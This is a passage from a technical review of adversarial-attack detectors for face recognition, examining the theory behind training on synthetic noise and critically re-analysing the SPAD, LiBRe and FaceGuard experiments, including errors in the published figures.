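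A covering trivially exists, because the ball covers everything inside it. The random variations are also single distributions, not open sets. One could draw a small ball around each, but the argument would still need a detector that is right at the centre of a small ball to be right throughout it, and the proofs give no reason why it would be.

A more basic problem is that if closeness to known attack noise were enough for the detector to flag an image, it would flag clean faces too. A clean face is a real face with zero noise added, and the proof places zero noise within ε of every attack, whereas it guarantees only that any two attacks are within 2ε of each other.

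Limiting how fast the detector's score can change would repair the argument only for unseen attacks that are closer to the training noise than a clean face is. Suppose the average score is 0.9 on the training noise and 0.1 on clean faces, and the training noise is at distance r from zero noise. The score must then be able to change by at least 0.8/r per unit of distance. For an unseen attack at distance D from the training noise, it could fall by 0.8 × D/r, which guarantees a score above that of a clean face only if D is smaller than r.

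That condition is very hard to meet with Euclidean distance in high dimensions. Fitting a Gaussian to FGSM noise at 5/255 would give a mean of zero and a standard deviation of roughly five steps. A random draw from that Gaussian is about 2,217 steps from zero noise and about 3,135 steps from the FGSM noise for any particular face, so the condition fails even for the attack used to fit the training noise.

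Perturbation Forgery could still work. In the skin example, this Gaussian noise raises the variance of the differences between neighbouring pixels to 51, the same as FGSM, while clean skin stays at 1. By this measure of texture, the attack is close to the training noise and the clean face is far from both. A covering argument based on such statistics might succeed, but it would have to show that unseen attacks have similar statistics, which the theorem does not address.

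### Robust detection implies robust classification

The most solid result in this area is Tramèr's (2021) proof, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, that anyone with a detector that catches every attack within a given distance could use it to build a robust classifier.

What Tramèr calls a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input, written ⊥. In face recognition, this corresponds to the matcher and the detector together, with the possible answers "match", "no match" and "reject". The system is robust on a photograph x with true label y if it classifies x correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version x̂ within distance ε. Its robust risk with detection is the share of photographs on which it fails this test:

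R^ε_adv-det(f) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

The expression 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Rejecting an unaltered photograph counts as a failure, so a system cannot score well by rejecting everything. For a classifier that cannot reject, the robust risk is the share of photographs that have at least one mislabelled version within the given distance.

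Tramèr's Theorem 4 applies to any metric. If a detector has error rate α on unaltered inputs and robust risk with detection β at distance ε, one can construct an explicit but computationally inefficient classifier with error rate at most α and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2.

The classifier runs the detector on the image and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. If it finds none, it guesses.

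Let x be a photograph on which the detector is robust up to distance ε, and let x̂ be an altered version within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct by assumption. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted image within ε/2 of x̂, because x itself is accepted and within range. By the triangle inequality, any image the search finds is at most ε from x. The detector is robust up to that distance, so the label it gives the found image is correct. If ε is 5/255, the new classifier is robust up to 2.5/255.

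Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a computationally inefficient detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If computing time is ignored, the option to reject therefore only doubles the distance that a defence can cover.

Nobody could run the constructed classifier on real photographs, because searching the whole neighbourhood of an image is intractable for a neural network. The theorem is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them, if their claims were true, would imply classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector's results on small images implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance where the best real one reached 30%. Most of the papers had tested only a few fixed attacks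 but treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

SPAD's high scores do not contradict the theorem, which applies only to a detector that is right at every point in the box for each face. A test on PGD uses one altered version of each face, so it checks only one point per box. The scores also cannot be converted into a robust risk, because AUROC alone gives no usable bound, and Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUROC. With a fixed threshold, the robust risk is at most the sum of the false-positive rate, the rate of missed attacks and the matcher's ordinary error rate, provided that the rate of missed attacks holds for the worst attack on each face and not just for the attacks in the test. For example, rates of 1%, 4% and 1% would give a bound of 6%.

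An "unseen attack" may be a standard algorithm missing from the training data, or it may be whatever alteration works best against the particular detector. For the first kind, average-case results on similar algorithms are relevant evidence. For the second, Deng and colleagues found that LiBRe failed on most attacks when the attacks also targeted the detector.

### The price of a guarantee

A recent method shows what a worst-case guarantee requires. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, start with the classifier's margin q, the gap between its highest score and the next highest. They also need a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the scores can change per unit of Euclidean distance. Any successful attack δ must then satisfy

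q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖ − q(x)

The margin q(x) of the clean image is never negative. A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε will therefore catch every successful attack of length up to ε, whichever algorithm produced it. If L is 1 and ε is 0.5, it rejects every input with a margin up to about 0.71, including any clean images in that range.

This guarantee can require rejecting many clean images. Useful values of L are not available for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them near each input, and the guarantee then covers only some of the attacks. Even with this weaker guarantee, one of their detectors wrongly rejected 93.6% of clean images on an ordinary network for small images, with ε at 0.5. Adversarial training of the network reduced this to 32.2%. On larger photographs, another network had a false-positive rate of only 3.6%, but with ε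 at 0.1. On the same scale, changing every value of a 256 by 256 face by 5/255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 8.7, far larger than either value of ε. The method also needs the protected network's scores.

More general theory leaves open whether face matching has a good worst-case defence. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following: (1) a defence that answers correctly or notices the attack, against all attackers with quadratically fewer resources, or (2) a single attack that fools all defenders with quadratically fewer resources, using inputs they cannot tell from natural ones.

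Robustness can also depend on whether the defender knows what kind of alteration to expect. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) constructs a task that a small classifier can solve robustly if it knows during training how the size of an alteration will be measured, but not if someone chooses the measure afterwards. The task is artificial, so the result proves only that such cases exist. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) gives a more hopeful bound, under which a classifier's performance carries over to a new attack that changes the classifier's features little. A detector cannot rely on that bound alone, because its features have to change when someone alters the image.

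### Which alterations each argument covers

The superset argument, the covering argument and the texture explanation all predict that the detector will catch fine-grained noise of about the same strength as the training noise. FGSM and PGD are the clearest examples. Detecting these attacks is therefore weak evidence for any one of the explanations.

Smooth noise within the limit is a better test. It lies in the box and satisfies the 2ε bound, so the superset and covering arguments predict that a detector trained on fine noise will catch it. The texture explanation predicts that the detector may miss it unless some of the training noise is smooth, which agrees with the results on TIM. It also predicts that the detector will miss more as the noise gets fainter, because the variance of the differences between neighbouring pixels approaches that of a clean photograph.

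Makeup attacks and printed glasses can exceed 5/255, which puts them outside the box and the theorem's bound. Perturbation Forgery applies its noise to selected regions of the face to cover such cases, but this step does not follow from the theorem. Any success against these attacks would have to come from a resemblance between the training patches and the traces the attacks leave. Tramèr's proof does not cover patches either, because a patch is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it changes, which is not a metric.

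A geometric attack such as GFLM can leave the box by moving part of the face very slightly. Shifting the edge of an eyelid by one pixel can change a pixel value by 60 steps, twelve times the limit, yet the result can have the same texture as an ordinary photograph. The arguments for noise training give no reason to expect a detector to catch such an image, or a portrait that a generative model makes from scratch, as in Adv-CPG. A detector might still pick up traces of the generator or of the resampling that warping requires, but only if they happen to resemble something in its training data.

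## Laboratory tests of the original method

If a detector learns texture, its success on an unseen attack should depend on how closely its training noise resembles that attack's traces. The first evidence on whether this holds for SPAD comes from the experiments Wang and colleagues published with it in 2023. The researchers measured how well detection carries over from one real attack to another, tested SPAD on ten attacks outside its training data, and then removed or replaced parts of the method.

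### How detection carries over between attacks

SPAD's design is based on an experiment with real attacks. Wang and colleagues trained five plain XceptionNets on CelebA-HQ, each on real faces and the output of a single attack, and tested every network on 1,000 faces from each attack. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, TIM, Adv-Makeup and DIM, a gradient-based attack that transforms the image before computing each gradient so that the noise works better on unknown matchers. The table shows the percentage of attacked faces that each network detected.

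| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on DIM | Trained on TIM | Trained on Adv-Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 71.3 | 22.1 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 19.9 |
| DIM | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 19.5 |
| TIM | 49.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 93.2 | 23.2 |
| Adv-Makeup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 |

FGSM, PGD and DIM are almost interchangeable as training data, since a network trained on any one of them detected at least 98.7% of the faces made with the other two. The same networks detected at most half of the TIM faces, and no network trained on a gradient-based attack detected any Adv-Makeup faces.

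The network trained on TIM detected 71% to 86% of the other gradient-based attacks, while the networks trained on PGD and DIM detected a far smaller share of TIM attacks. This may be because TIM's smoothed noise contains mostly slow variation, while fine, random-looking noise such as FGSM's contains some slow variation as well as fast. A network that detects unusual slow variation would then find some in FGSM, but one that relies on fast variation would find little in TIM.

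The table covers only attacked faces, so a network that flagged every image would score 100 throughout. This matters most for the network trained on Adv-Makeup. If it also flagged a fifth of clean faces, its score of about 20% on gradient-based attacks would be no better than chance. The zeros in the bottom row are unlikely to come from a badly placed threshold, because in a later experiment a version of SPAD trained on FGSM faces had an AUROC of 52.1% on Adv-Makeup, close to guessing.

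Wang and colleagues also measured the similarity of the attacks directly. For the Fréchet Inception distance, they passed the images through Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs, and compared the mean and covariance of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, which the covering argument also uses, but here it is computed on features instead of pixels. They concluded that gradient-based attacks somewhat resemble one another but are not close to generative attacks. They also compared the attacks using LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. Neither measure shows how similar two attacks must be for a detector of one to catch the other. The cross-attack table reports direct tests of this.

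Their third measurement used K-means, which sorts data into a chosen number of clusters by repeatedly assigning each item to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its items. They sorted the noise from seven gradient-based attacks into seven clusters, reasoning that attacks with nothing in common would each get their own. They write in the appendix that every cluster contains noise from more than one attack, but their figures show that FGSM, MIM and TIM each have a cluster that contains no other attack. A fourth cluster is 98.6% PGD. Only BIM, RFGSM and DIM are mixed together, in the remaining three clusters.

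The clustering therefore suggests that several of the attacks are easy to tell apart. This doesn't refute SPAD's premise, because two kinds of noise can differ from each other and still share whatever distinguishes them from a clean face. FGSM and PGD, for example, fall into separate clusters, yet a network trained on either one detected at least 99.4% of the other.

### Set-up of the main tests

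Wang and colleagues used eight gradient-based attacks, all targeting ArcFace: FGSM, BIM, PGD, RFGSM, MIM, DIM, TIM and TIPIM. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. RFGSM takes a random step before following the gradient, and MIM carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. TIPIM, designed for faces, pushes the photograph towards another person's identity. In the main tests, the attacks took ten steps of 1/255 with a total limit of 5/255. At this strength, very few of the images fooled ArcFace.

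The researchers selected everyone in Labeled Faces in the Wild with at least two photographs. They kept each person's first photograph as a reference and attacked the rest, which gave 7,484 images per attack. They also attacked faces from CelebA-HQ, the only dataset on which they tested the two generative attacks, Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN. Each test compared 1,000 real faces with 1,000 attacked ones.

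With samples of this size, the standard error of the AUROC is approximately 0.4 percentage points at an AUROC of 96.6%, 0.7 at 89.7% and 1.3 near 50%, using a standard approximation. Differences of about one point between two versions of a detector may therefore be due to chance. Repeated training runs would add further variation, but Wang and colleagues report a single figure for each test and no spread over such runs.

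They also do not say how they divided the photographs, or the people in them, between training and testing. If some of the clean test faces were also in the training set, the network would probably classify them more accurately than the faces of new users, and the scores would be too high.

### Scores on the ten attacks

SPAD ranked almost every attacked LFW face above almost every clean one, and did slightly worse on CelebA-HQ. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

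| Attack | LFW | CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99.7 |
| BIM | 100 | 99.0 |
| PGD | 100 | 99.6 |
| RFGSM | 100 | 99.4 |
| MIM | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| DIM | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| TIM | 100 | 96.2 |
| TIPIM | 100 | 91.7 |
| Adv-Makeup | not tested | 96.6 |
| AMT-GAN | not tested | 89.7 |

The averages for the gradient-based attacks are 99.95% on LFW and 97.9% on CelebA-HQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that CelebA-HQ is harder because its photographs have higher resolution and more varied backgrounds. Resizing may also play a part. LFW photographs are only 250 pixels wide, so cropping the face and resizing it to 256 pixels enlarges it and makes neighbouring pixels more alike. If the attack noise was added after resizing, it would stand out against the smoother image. CelebA-HQ faces start at 1,024 pixels and keep much more real detail when shrunk to 256, which can hide noise.

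The scores for TIPIM and AMT-GAN could be inadequate in practice, even though they look high. The following estimates assume that the detector's scores for clean and attacked faces follow two bell curves of equal width, and that an operator sets the threshold to flag 1% of clean faces. With an AUROC of 99.7%, the detector would catch about 94% of attacks. It would catch about 60% at 96.6%, the figure for Adv-Makeup, about 36% at 91.7%, and about 30% at 89.7%. These conversions are rough because the real curves may have other shapes, and Wang and colleagues did not report detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate.

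The group later compared SPAD with Perturbation Forgery. In an early version of that work, *Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a score of 92.56% for SPAD on TIPIM at a strength of 4/255. They do not say which photographs they used. If they used LFW, as they did for their physical attacks, the score is well below the earlier 100%, perhaps because the noise was weaker or because they resized LFW faces to 112 pixels. If they used CelebA-HQ, the score is close to the earlier 91.7%.

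Wang, Li and colleagues report scores for SPAD against generative attacks that are probably the original figures with one more decimal, rather than results from a second test. They give 96.57% for Adv-Makeup and 89.69% for AMT-GAN, and their scores for three other detectors also match the 2023 figures after rounding. However, they say they ran Adv-Makeup on a dataset called Makeup, with 333 photographs of faces before makeup and 302 after, whereas the 2023 paper names CelebA-HQ. At least one of these descriptions seems to be wrong, so it is unclear which dataset the best-known result against makeup is based on.

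### Comparison with other detectors

Wang and colleagues compared SPAD with seven earlier detectors, of which LID and SID were designed for adversarial images. LID, short for local intrinsic dimensionality, measures how quickly an image gains neighbours in a network's feature space as the search radius grows. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line and quadruples it if they fill a flat sheet. Attacked images tend to gain neighbours faster than clean ones. SID builds a second classifier using a wavelet transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail. It then looks for images on which this classifier and the original one react differently. Both detectors have to be trained on a known attack, which in these tests was FGSM.

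ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and ReAct come from out-of-distribution detection and use no attack images. ODIN rescales a classifier's scores and changes the image slightly to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, then uses the classifier's confidence as a sign that the input is familiar. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the training data, relative to the features' normal variation. SPAD's formula for virtual outliers uses the same distance. ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network before computing a score, because unfamiliar inputs often produce them.

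The remaining two detect deepfakes. The one by He and colleagues reconstructs a photograph and examines what the reconstruction misses, and the one by Luo and colleagues looks for traces of forgery in fine detail. Wang and colleagues used both without retraining them. One had been trained on CelebA-HQ and the other on FaceForensics++, a set of deepfake videos.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The first two columns average the eight gradient-based attacks, and the last averages the two generative ones.

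| Detector | LFW | CelebA-HQ | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN | Generative mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 71.7 | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| SID | 82.2 | 79.9 | – | – | – |
| ODIN | 74.1 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 69.7 | 66.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 91.2 | 91.5 | 72.3 | 78.2 | 75.3 |
| ReAct | 90.4 | 90.9 | 77.6 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| He and colleagues | – | – | 52.5 | 88.2 | 70.4 |
| Luo and colleagues | – | – | 61.8 | 65.1 | 63.5 |
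| SPAD | 99.95 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

Two of the generative means differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues printed 62.0 for Luo and colleagues' detector, but the average of 61.8 and 65.1 is 63.5. For the Mahalanobis detector they printed 72.3, which is its score on Adv-Makeup alone; the correct mean is 75.3. Both mistakes make the older detectors look slightly worse, but neither changes the ranking.

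SPAD's largest lead is on Adv-Makeup, where it scored 19 points above ReAct. On AMT-GAN, it leads He and colleagues' deepfake detector by only 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. That detector scored 88.2% on AMT-GAN without any adaptation to the task, so deepfake detection seems to generalise to this attack, although Wang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that it does not generalise to adversarial faces. AMT-GAN redraws the whole face, so it may leave traces like those of an ordinary GAN, while Adv-Makeup changes only the area around the eyes.

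The comparison favours SPAD in several ways. LID and SID were trained on one attack, while SPAD was trained on noise and patches designed to resemble several. The two deepfake detectors were built to detect a different kind of manipulation. ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and ReAct received only real faces, with no artificial noise. Wang and colleagues do not say which network supplied the features for these three, but they list them, like LID and SID, as needing access to the protected matcher. If the features came from ArcFace, the detectors had to find attacks that had hardly changed ArcFace's representation of the face. SPAD works from the pixels, which contain the noise whether or not it fools a matcher.

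The comparison also lacks a detector built specifically for adversarial faces. FaceGuard, which generates its own attacks during training, had been available since 2020 and would have been a closer match than a deepfake detector.

LID's scores also depend heavily on how a researcher sets it up. In one version of their paper, Wang, Li and colleagues gave LID an AUROC of 68.4% on BIM at 4/255, using ImageNet100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object. The published version, *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, gives it 97.8% on the same attack at the same strength. The group's new detector scores 99.1% in both versions. LID is not a reliable baseline for measuring progress if its score can rise 29 points between two versions of a paper, and its average of 58.6% on CelebA-HQ may also be partly due to its settings.

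SPAD's margins over LID, SID and the deepfake detectors are therefore weak evidence about whether artificial noise is better than other training data, although the accuracy of SPAD's own scores is unaffected. The experiments in which Wang and colleagues changed only parts of SPAD are more informative on that question.

### Which component carries which result

In these experiments, all on CelebA-HQ, Wang and colleagues replaced or removed one component at a time. They also trained plain XceptionNets on a single type of artificial perturbation. The table gives AUROC in percent.

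| Version | FGSM | DIM | TIM | TIPIM | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPAD | 99.7 | 99.5 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 96.6 | 89.7 |
| FGSM faces instead of self-perturbed faces | 100 | 92.5 | 72.4 | 66.1 | 52.1 | 50.8 |
| Without max-pooling | 99.2 | 99.0 | 96.8 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Without uncertainty term | 99.7 | 99.0 | 95.5 | 91.2 | 95.1 | 88.4 |
| Plain network, point-wise noise only | 99.6 | – | 64.5 | 68.6 | 50.8 | 50.1 |
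| Plain network, block-wise noise only | 81.4 | – | 98.9 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 62.3 |
| Plain network, colour patches only | 65.5 | – | 70.7 | 68.0 | 85.5 | 78.0 |

The training images matter by far the most. Replacing them with FGSM faces lowered the AUROC by 24 points on TIM, 26 on TIPIM, 44 on Adv-Makeup and 39 on AMT-GAN. Training on FGSM faces gave a better result only on FGSM itself, by 0.3 points.

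However, this comparison sets three kinds of artificial perturbation against only one real attack, and a developer willing to run attacks would normally train on several. Judging by the cross-attack table, adding TIM and Adv-Makeup faces to the FGSM faces would probably have closed most of the gap on those two attacks. It would be more useful to know whether a detector trained on a varied set of real attacks catches TIPIM or AMT-GAN as well as SPAD does, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

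The DIM result is also odd. In the cross-attack table, a plain network trained on FGSM caught 99.7% of DIM faces, but one with max-pooling and the uncertainty term added had an AUROC of only 92.5% on DIM. If the plain network had few false positives, its AUROC must have been higher. The added parts, which Wang and colleagues designed for self-perturbation, may have made the FGSM-trained network worse. If so, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of artificial noise.

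No single perturbation prepared the network for every attack. Point-wise noise helped it detect FGSM but was useless against both makeup attacks. Block-wise noise was best for TIM and also helped with Adv-Makeup, perhaps because both leave areas of slightly shifted colour. On TIM, a plain network trained only on block-wise noise beat the full system, 98.9% to 96.2%, so training on a mixture seems to weaken detection slightly. The combination helped most against TIPIM, where no single perturbation got above 81.7% but the full training set reached 88.5% even without max-pooling.

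Among generative attacks, colour patches alone gave 85.5% on Adv-Makeup and 78.0% on AMT-GAN. In a separate experiment, self-perturbed faces with average pooling and no uncertainty term gave 89.8% and 81.9%. Max-pooling raised these scores by five to seven points, to 95.1% and 88.4%, and the uncertainty term brought them to the final 96.6% and 89.7%. The patches therefore account for most of the improvement over guessing.

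The increase of about four points between the first two pairs of scores is hard to interpret. If the network in the second test trained on all the perturbations, the increase probably came from adding noise to the patches. But the instructions in Wang and colleagues' code repository use the GC_CA configuration for generative attacks, and GC is their abbreviation for the gradient colour patches. If the network trained only on patches, both tests used nearly the same method, and the difference indicates how much the scores vary with the training settings.

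In tests by Wang and colleagues, a majority vote among the regions did even worse than averaging, scoring 87.5% on Adv-Makeup and 80.4% on AMT-GAN. Max-pooling made little difference on gradient-based attacks except TIPIM, where it raised the score by 3.2 points. It lowered the score on TIM by 0.6 points.

The case for the uncertainty term is weaker than they suggest. With average pooling, it added only 0.2 points on Adv-Makeup and 0.1 on AMT-GAN. They report that it did better than two other out-of-distribution training methods, GODIN (72.0% and 79.5%) and LogitNorm (69.4% and 63.4%). But the same network scored 89.8% and 81.9% without any of these additions, so the uncertainty term did better mainly because the other two methods lowered the scores.

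Wang and colleagues also mapped the noise in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. The artificial noise lies close to most of the attack noise and far from zero noise, but some TIM images lie outside the area it covers. The researchers credit the regularisation with separating these images from real faces anyway, but the score on TIM rose only from 95.5% without it to 96.2% with it. The map is also weak evidence, because t-SNE preserves which items are neighbours much better than it preserves larger distances.

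Wang and colleagues put the colour patches around the eyes, nose and mouth because they expected generative attacks to leave traces there. They treat SPAD's success against makeup as confirmation, but they did not test the placement directly by putting the same patches on the cheeks and forehead and comparing the scores. It is therefore unclear whether the patches work because of their position, their soft edges, or their strength and variety.

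### Tests on photographs of objects

To check that the method does not depend on faces, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel-wide images of animals and vehicles, and on the larger photographs of ImageNet. They used only the point-wise and block-wise noise. With attacks at 5/255, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 99.6% to 99.8% for six gradient-based attacks and 94.4% for TIM. On ImageNet it was between 98.3% and 99.3% for all seven attacks.

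These results suggest that the noise works because of low-level image texture, since nothing about it is specific to faces. Wang and colleagues call the method "domain-agnostic", but that is true only of the training procedure. They had to train a new detector for each dataset, and the one trained on LFW failed on CelebA-HQ.

Later figures from the group are less consistent. For ImageNet100 at 4/255, Wang, Li and colleagues report SPAD scores between 93.0% and 94.2% on eight gradient-based attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* reports scores between 98.2% and 98.9% on the same attacks. Both sets are high, but the first has about four times the share of wrongly ranked pairs.

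The later CIFAR-10 scores may also be attributed to the wrong detector. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* lists SPAD in a table at 99.4% to 99.9% on nine attacks. Five of these scores appear again, identical to the last printed digit, in a chart that is supposed to show Perturbation Forgery's results with FGSM as its starting attack. The table gives Perturbation Forgery different scores on those five attacks. Either the table or the chart is probably mislabeled, so the scores add little to the 2023 results.

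### Attacks unseen by the network but known to its designers

SPAD's network never trained on the output of any of the ten attacks, but its designers knew all of them and modelled the synthetic perturbations on both kinds. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues name Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN as new attacks that existing detectors miss, and they then test SPAD on both. A critic could fairly object that the perturbations gave the detector information about the attacks, even though it saw no examples of them.

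The patches have many adjustable settings, such as their number, size and strength, and knowledge of the attacks could also have influenced these. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the values. If they tried several and kept those that worked best on Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN, they used the test results to design the detector, and the scores would be too optimistic for a new makeup attack.

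Research on other kinds of anomaly supports the objection. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2023) studies detectors that, like SPAD, learn from normal images and artificially altered copies. According to the paper, the type of alteration and settings such as the amount of blur have a very large effect on accuracy. Such detectors work well when the alteration closely imitates whatever produces the real anomalies. The paper's method chooses the settings automatically, but it uses unlabelled images that include real anomalies, so it still depends on information about them.

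SPAD's experiments suggest how much the detector's performance depends on the designers' knowledge of attacks. If they had known only about FGSM and similar attacks, and had therefore used only point-wise noise, the detector would have been excellent on FGSM, poor on TIM and unable to detect makeup attacks. With block-wise noise alone, it would have reached 76.5% on Adv-Makeup and 62.3% on AMT-GAN, still far below the final scores. Each time the designers accounted for another kind of trace, the detector improved mainly on attacks that leave that trace.

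The Mahalanobis detector learned from real faces without any simulated attacks. On CelebA-HQ, it averaged 91.5% against gradient-based attacks, compared with SPAD's 97.9%. Much of the detection may therefore be possible without knowledge of the noise, although the Mahalanobis detector needs access to the matcher. The gap was 18 points on the two generative attacks, where knowledge of the likely traces seems to matter more.

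The objection limits what the scores prove, but they still have some value. The designers needed only a rough idea of the texture, strength and position of the traces, not the attack software or a matcher to run it against. One set of perturbations covered eight gradient-based attacks with different algorithms. A defender who learns the general character of a new attack, perhaps from a published description, could imitate it before collecting any examples. That is useful, although it does not amount to detecting attacks nobody has thought of.

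Diffusion-based attacks come closest to testing SPAD on attacks its inventors did not know about. Diff-Attack, which alters an image with a diffusion model, appeared in May 2023, three months before SPAD was published, and SPAD's inventors mention no attack of this kind. Wang, Li and colleagues report that on ImageNet100 SPAD had an AUROC of 88.6% on Diff-Attack and 88.8% on Diff-PGD, another diffusion-based attack. Its AUROC on three GAN-based attacks, CDA, TTP and M3D, was between 89.8% and 93.9%.

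If these scores are right, SPAD retains much of its ability on attacks that its designers did not have in mind. But the scores are for objects, not faces, and they come from the same early version of the paper, where SPAD's results on gradient-based attacks were about five points lower than in the published version. The colour patches also require facial landmarks, which photographs of objects such as parachutes lack, and Wang, Li and colleagues do not explain what they used instead. If they trained SPAD only on point-wise and block-wise noise, it did much better against generative attacks on objects than it did against makeup on faces when trained on either type alone, and nothing in the experiments explains the difference.

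## Experiments with other substitutes for attack data

SPAD's noise and colour patches are one kind of substitute attack example, an image that a detector is trained to classify as adversarial in place of real attack output. LiBRe, which appeared two years before SPAD, uses plain uniform noise. FaceGuard trains a generator that keeps producing new perturbations. Perturbation Forgery, a later detector from SPAD's group, imitates the noise of one real attack.

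### Uniform noise in the last layers of a face matcher

A detector trained on uniform noise may work even though the noise does not cover every attack in any useful sense. Deng and colleagues tested such a detector, LiBRe, on faces. LiBRe is part of the face matcher itself. To build it, they make 20 copies of the last block of layers in a trained matcher. The copies share all the earlier layers, and each produces its own vector for a face. They then train the matcher further, assigning each photograph to a random copy, so the copies become different from one another while all of them continue to learn to recognise people.

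LiBRe scores an image by how much the copies disagree about it:

U(x) = (Σₜ ‖zₜ‖² − T‖z̄‖²) / (T − 1)

Here zₜ is the vector from copy t, T is the number of copies and z̄ is the average of the vectors. If the vectors had one component and three copies gave 1, 2 and 3, U would be (14 − 12)/2, or 1. If all three gave 2, U would be 0.

Training uses faces with uniform noise to make the copies produce different vectors. For each noisy face, the program picks two copies at random and rewards the squared distance between their vectors, up to a cap of 1. Without the cap, training could improve its score indefinitely by pushing the vectors further apart. On clean faces, the ordinary recognition loss requires every copy to identify the person, which keeps their vectors close together.

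Deng and colleagues built LiBRe into three matchers, each trained with a different loss function, and averaged the results over several sets of test photographs. The attacks tried to stop a photograph from matching another of the same person. The AUROC was between 99.8% and 100% on all nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DIM and TIM. LiBRe barely reduced recognition accuracy, and with the ArcFace loss, accuracy on LFW rose from 99.33% to 99.43%.

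These attacks were strong, however, with a perturbation strength of 16/255 in all the experiments, more than three times the 5/255 in SPAD's main tests. The training noise on faces was at least as strong, with a limit that varied between 16/255 and 32/255. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show how well LiBRe would detect weaker attacks.

The noise seems to be essential. Deng and colleagues also tested a simpler network that measured uncertainty in its last layers but had no noise training. On faces, with the ArcFace loss, its AUROC was 100% on BIM and TIM, 0.1% on FGSM and 0% on DIM. An AUROC of 0% means the network was less uncertain about every attacked face than about any clean one. Treating low uncertainty as the sign of an attack would make the network detect FGSM and DIM but miss BIM and TIM. On ImageNet, adding the noise training to this network raised its AUROC from 2.9% to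 99.0% on FGSM and from 2.1% to 98.9% on DIM.

LiBRe's high score on TIM doesn't contradict the idea that a detector trained on fine noise misses smooth attacks, because the network without noise training also scored 100% on TIM faces. At this strength, the attack apparently disturbs the matcher's features so much that the detector can catch it without substitute examples.

LiBRe meets two of the stricter meanings of "without attack data", because its training uses no attack images and runs no attack. On faces, the noise also reflects almost no knowledge of attacks beyond their likely strength, so LiBRe relies on less prior knowledge of attacks than SPAD. But it needs full access to the matcher and changes its weights, so an organisation that bought its matcher as a closed product cannot use it.

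LiBRe also limits SPAD's claim to be first. Wang and colleagues write that they were the first to train a detector of adversarial faces "using only real faces and their self-perturbations", without access to the matcher. Deng and colleagues had already trained one on real faces and noisy copies, so the claim holds only because it specifies no access to the matcher. Wang and colleagues cite LiBRe and note that its attacks were stronger than theirs, but they left it out of their comparison.

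### A generator that learns alongside the detector

FaceGuard, by Deb and colleagues, uses perturbations that fool a face matcher, whereas random noise normally leaves the matcher's decision unchanged. A generator network takes a real face x and a list z of 128 random numbers, and outputs a perturbation. Its training combines several losses. One rewards it for lowering the similarity that the matcher FaceNet computes between the altered face and the original. Another penalises large perturbations. A third comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell altered faces from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic images.

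These losses alone would let the generator find one effective perturbation for each face and repeat it, and the detector would then learn only that perturbation. The diversity loss is meant to prevent this:

L_div = −(1/N) Σ ‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖₁ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁

G is the generator, N is the number of training iterations, and the bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. If two random lists differ by a total of 140 and the resulting perturbations differ by 700, the ratio is 5. If the random numbers don't affect the generator's output, the perturbations are identical and the ratio is 0. Because of the minus sign, minimising the loss makes the perturbations more varied.

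The paper's main text gets this sign wrong. It subtracts the diversity loss from the generator's objective, and the two minus signs cancel, so training would make the perturbations more alike. The algorithm in the appendix correctly adds the loss and is the version to follow when rebuilding FaceGuard.

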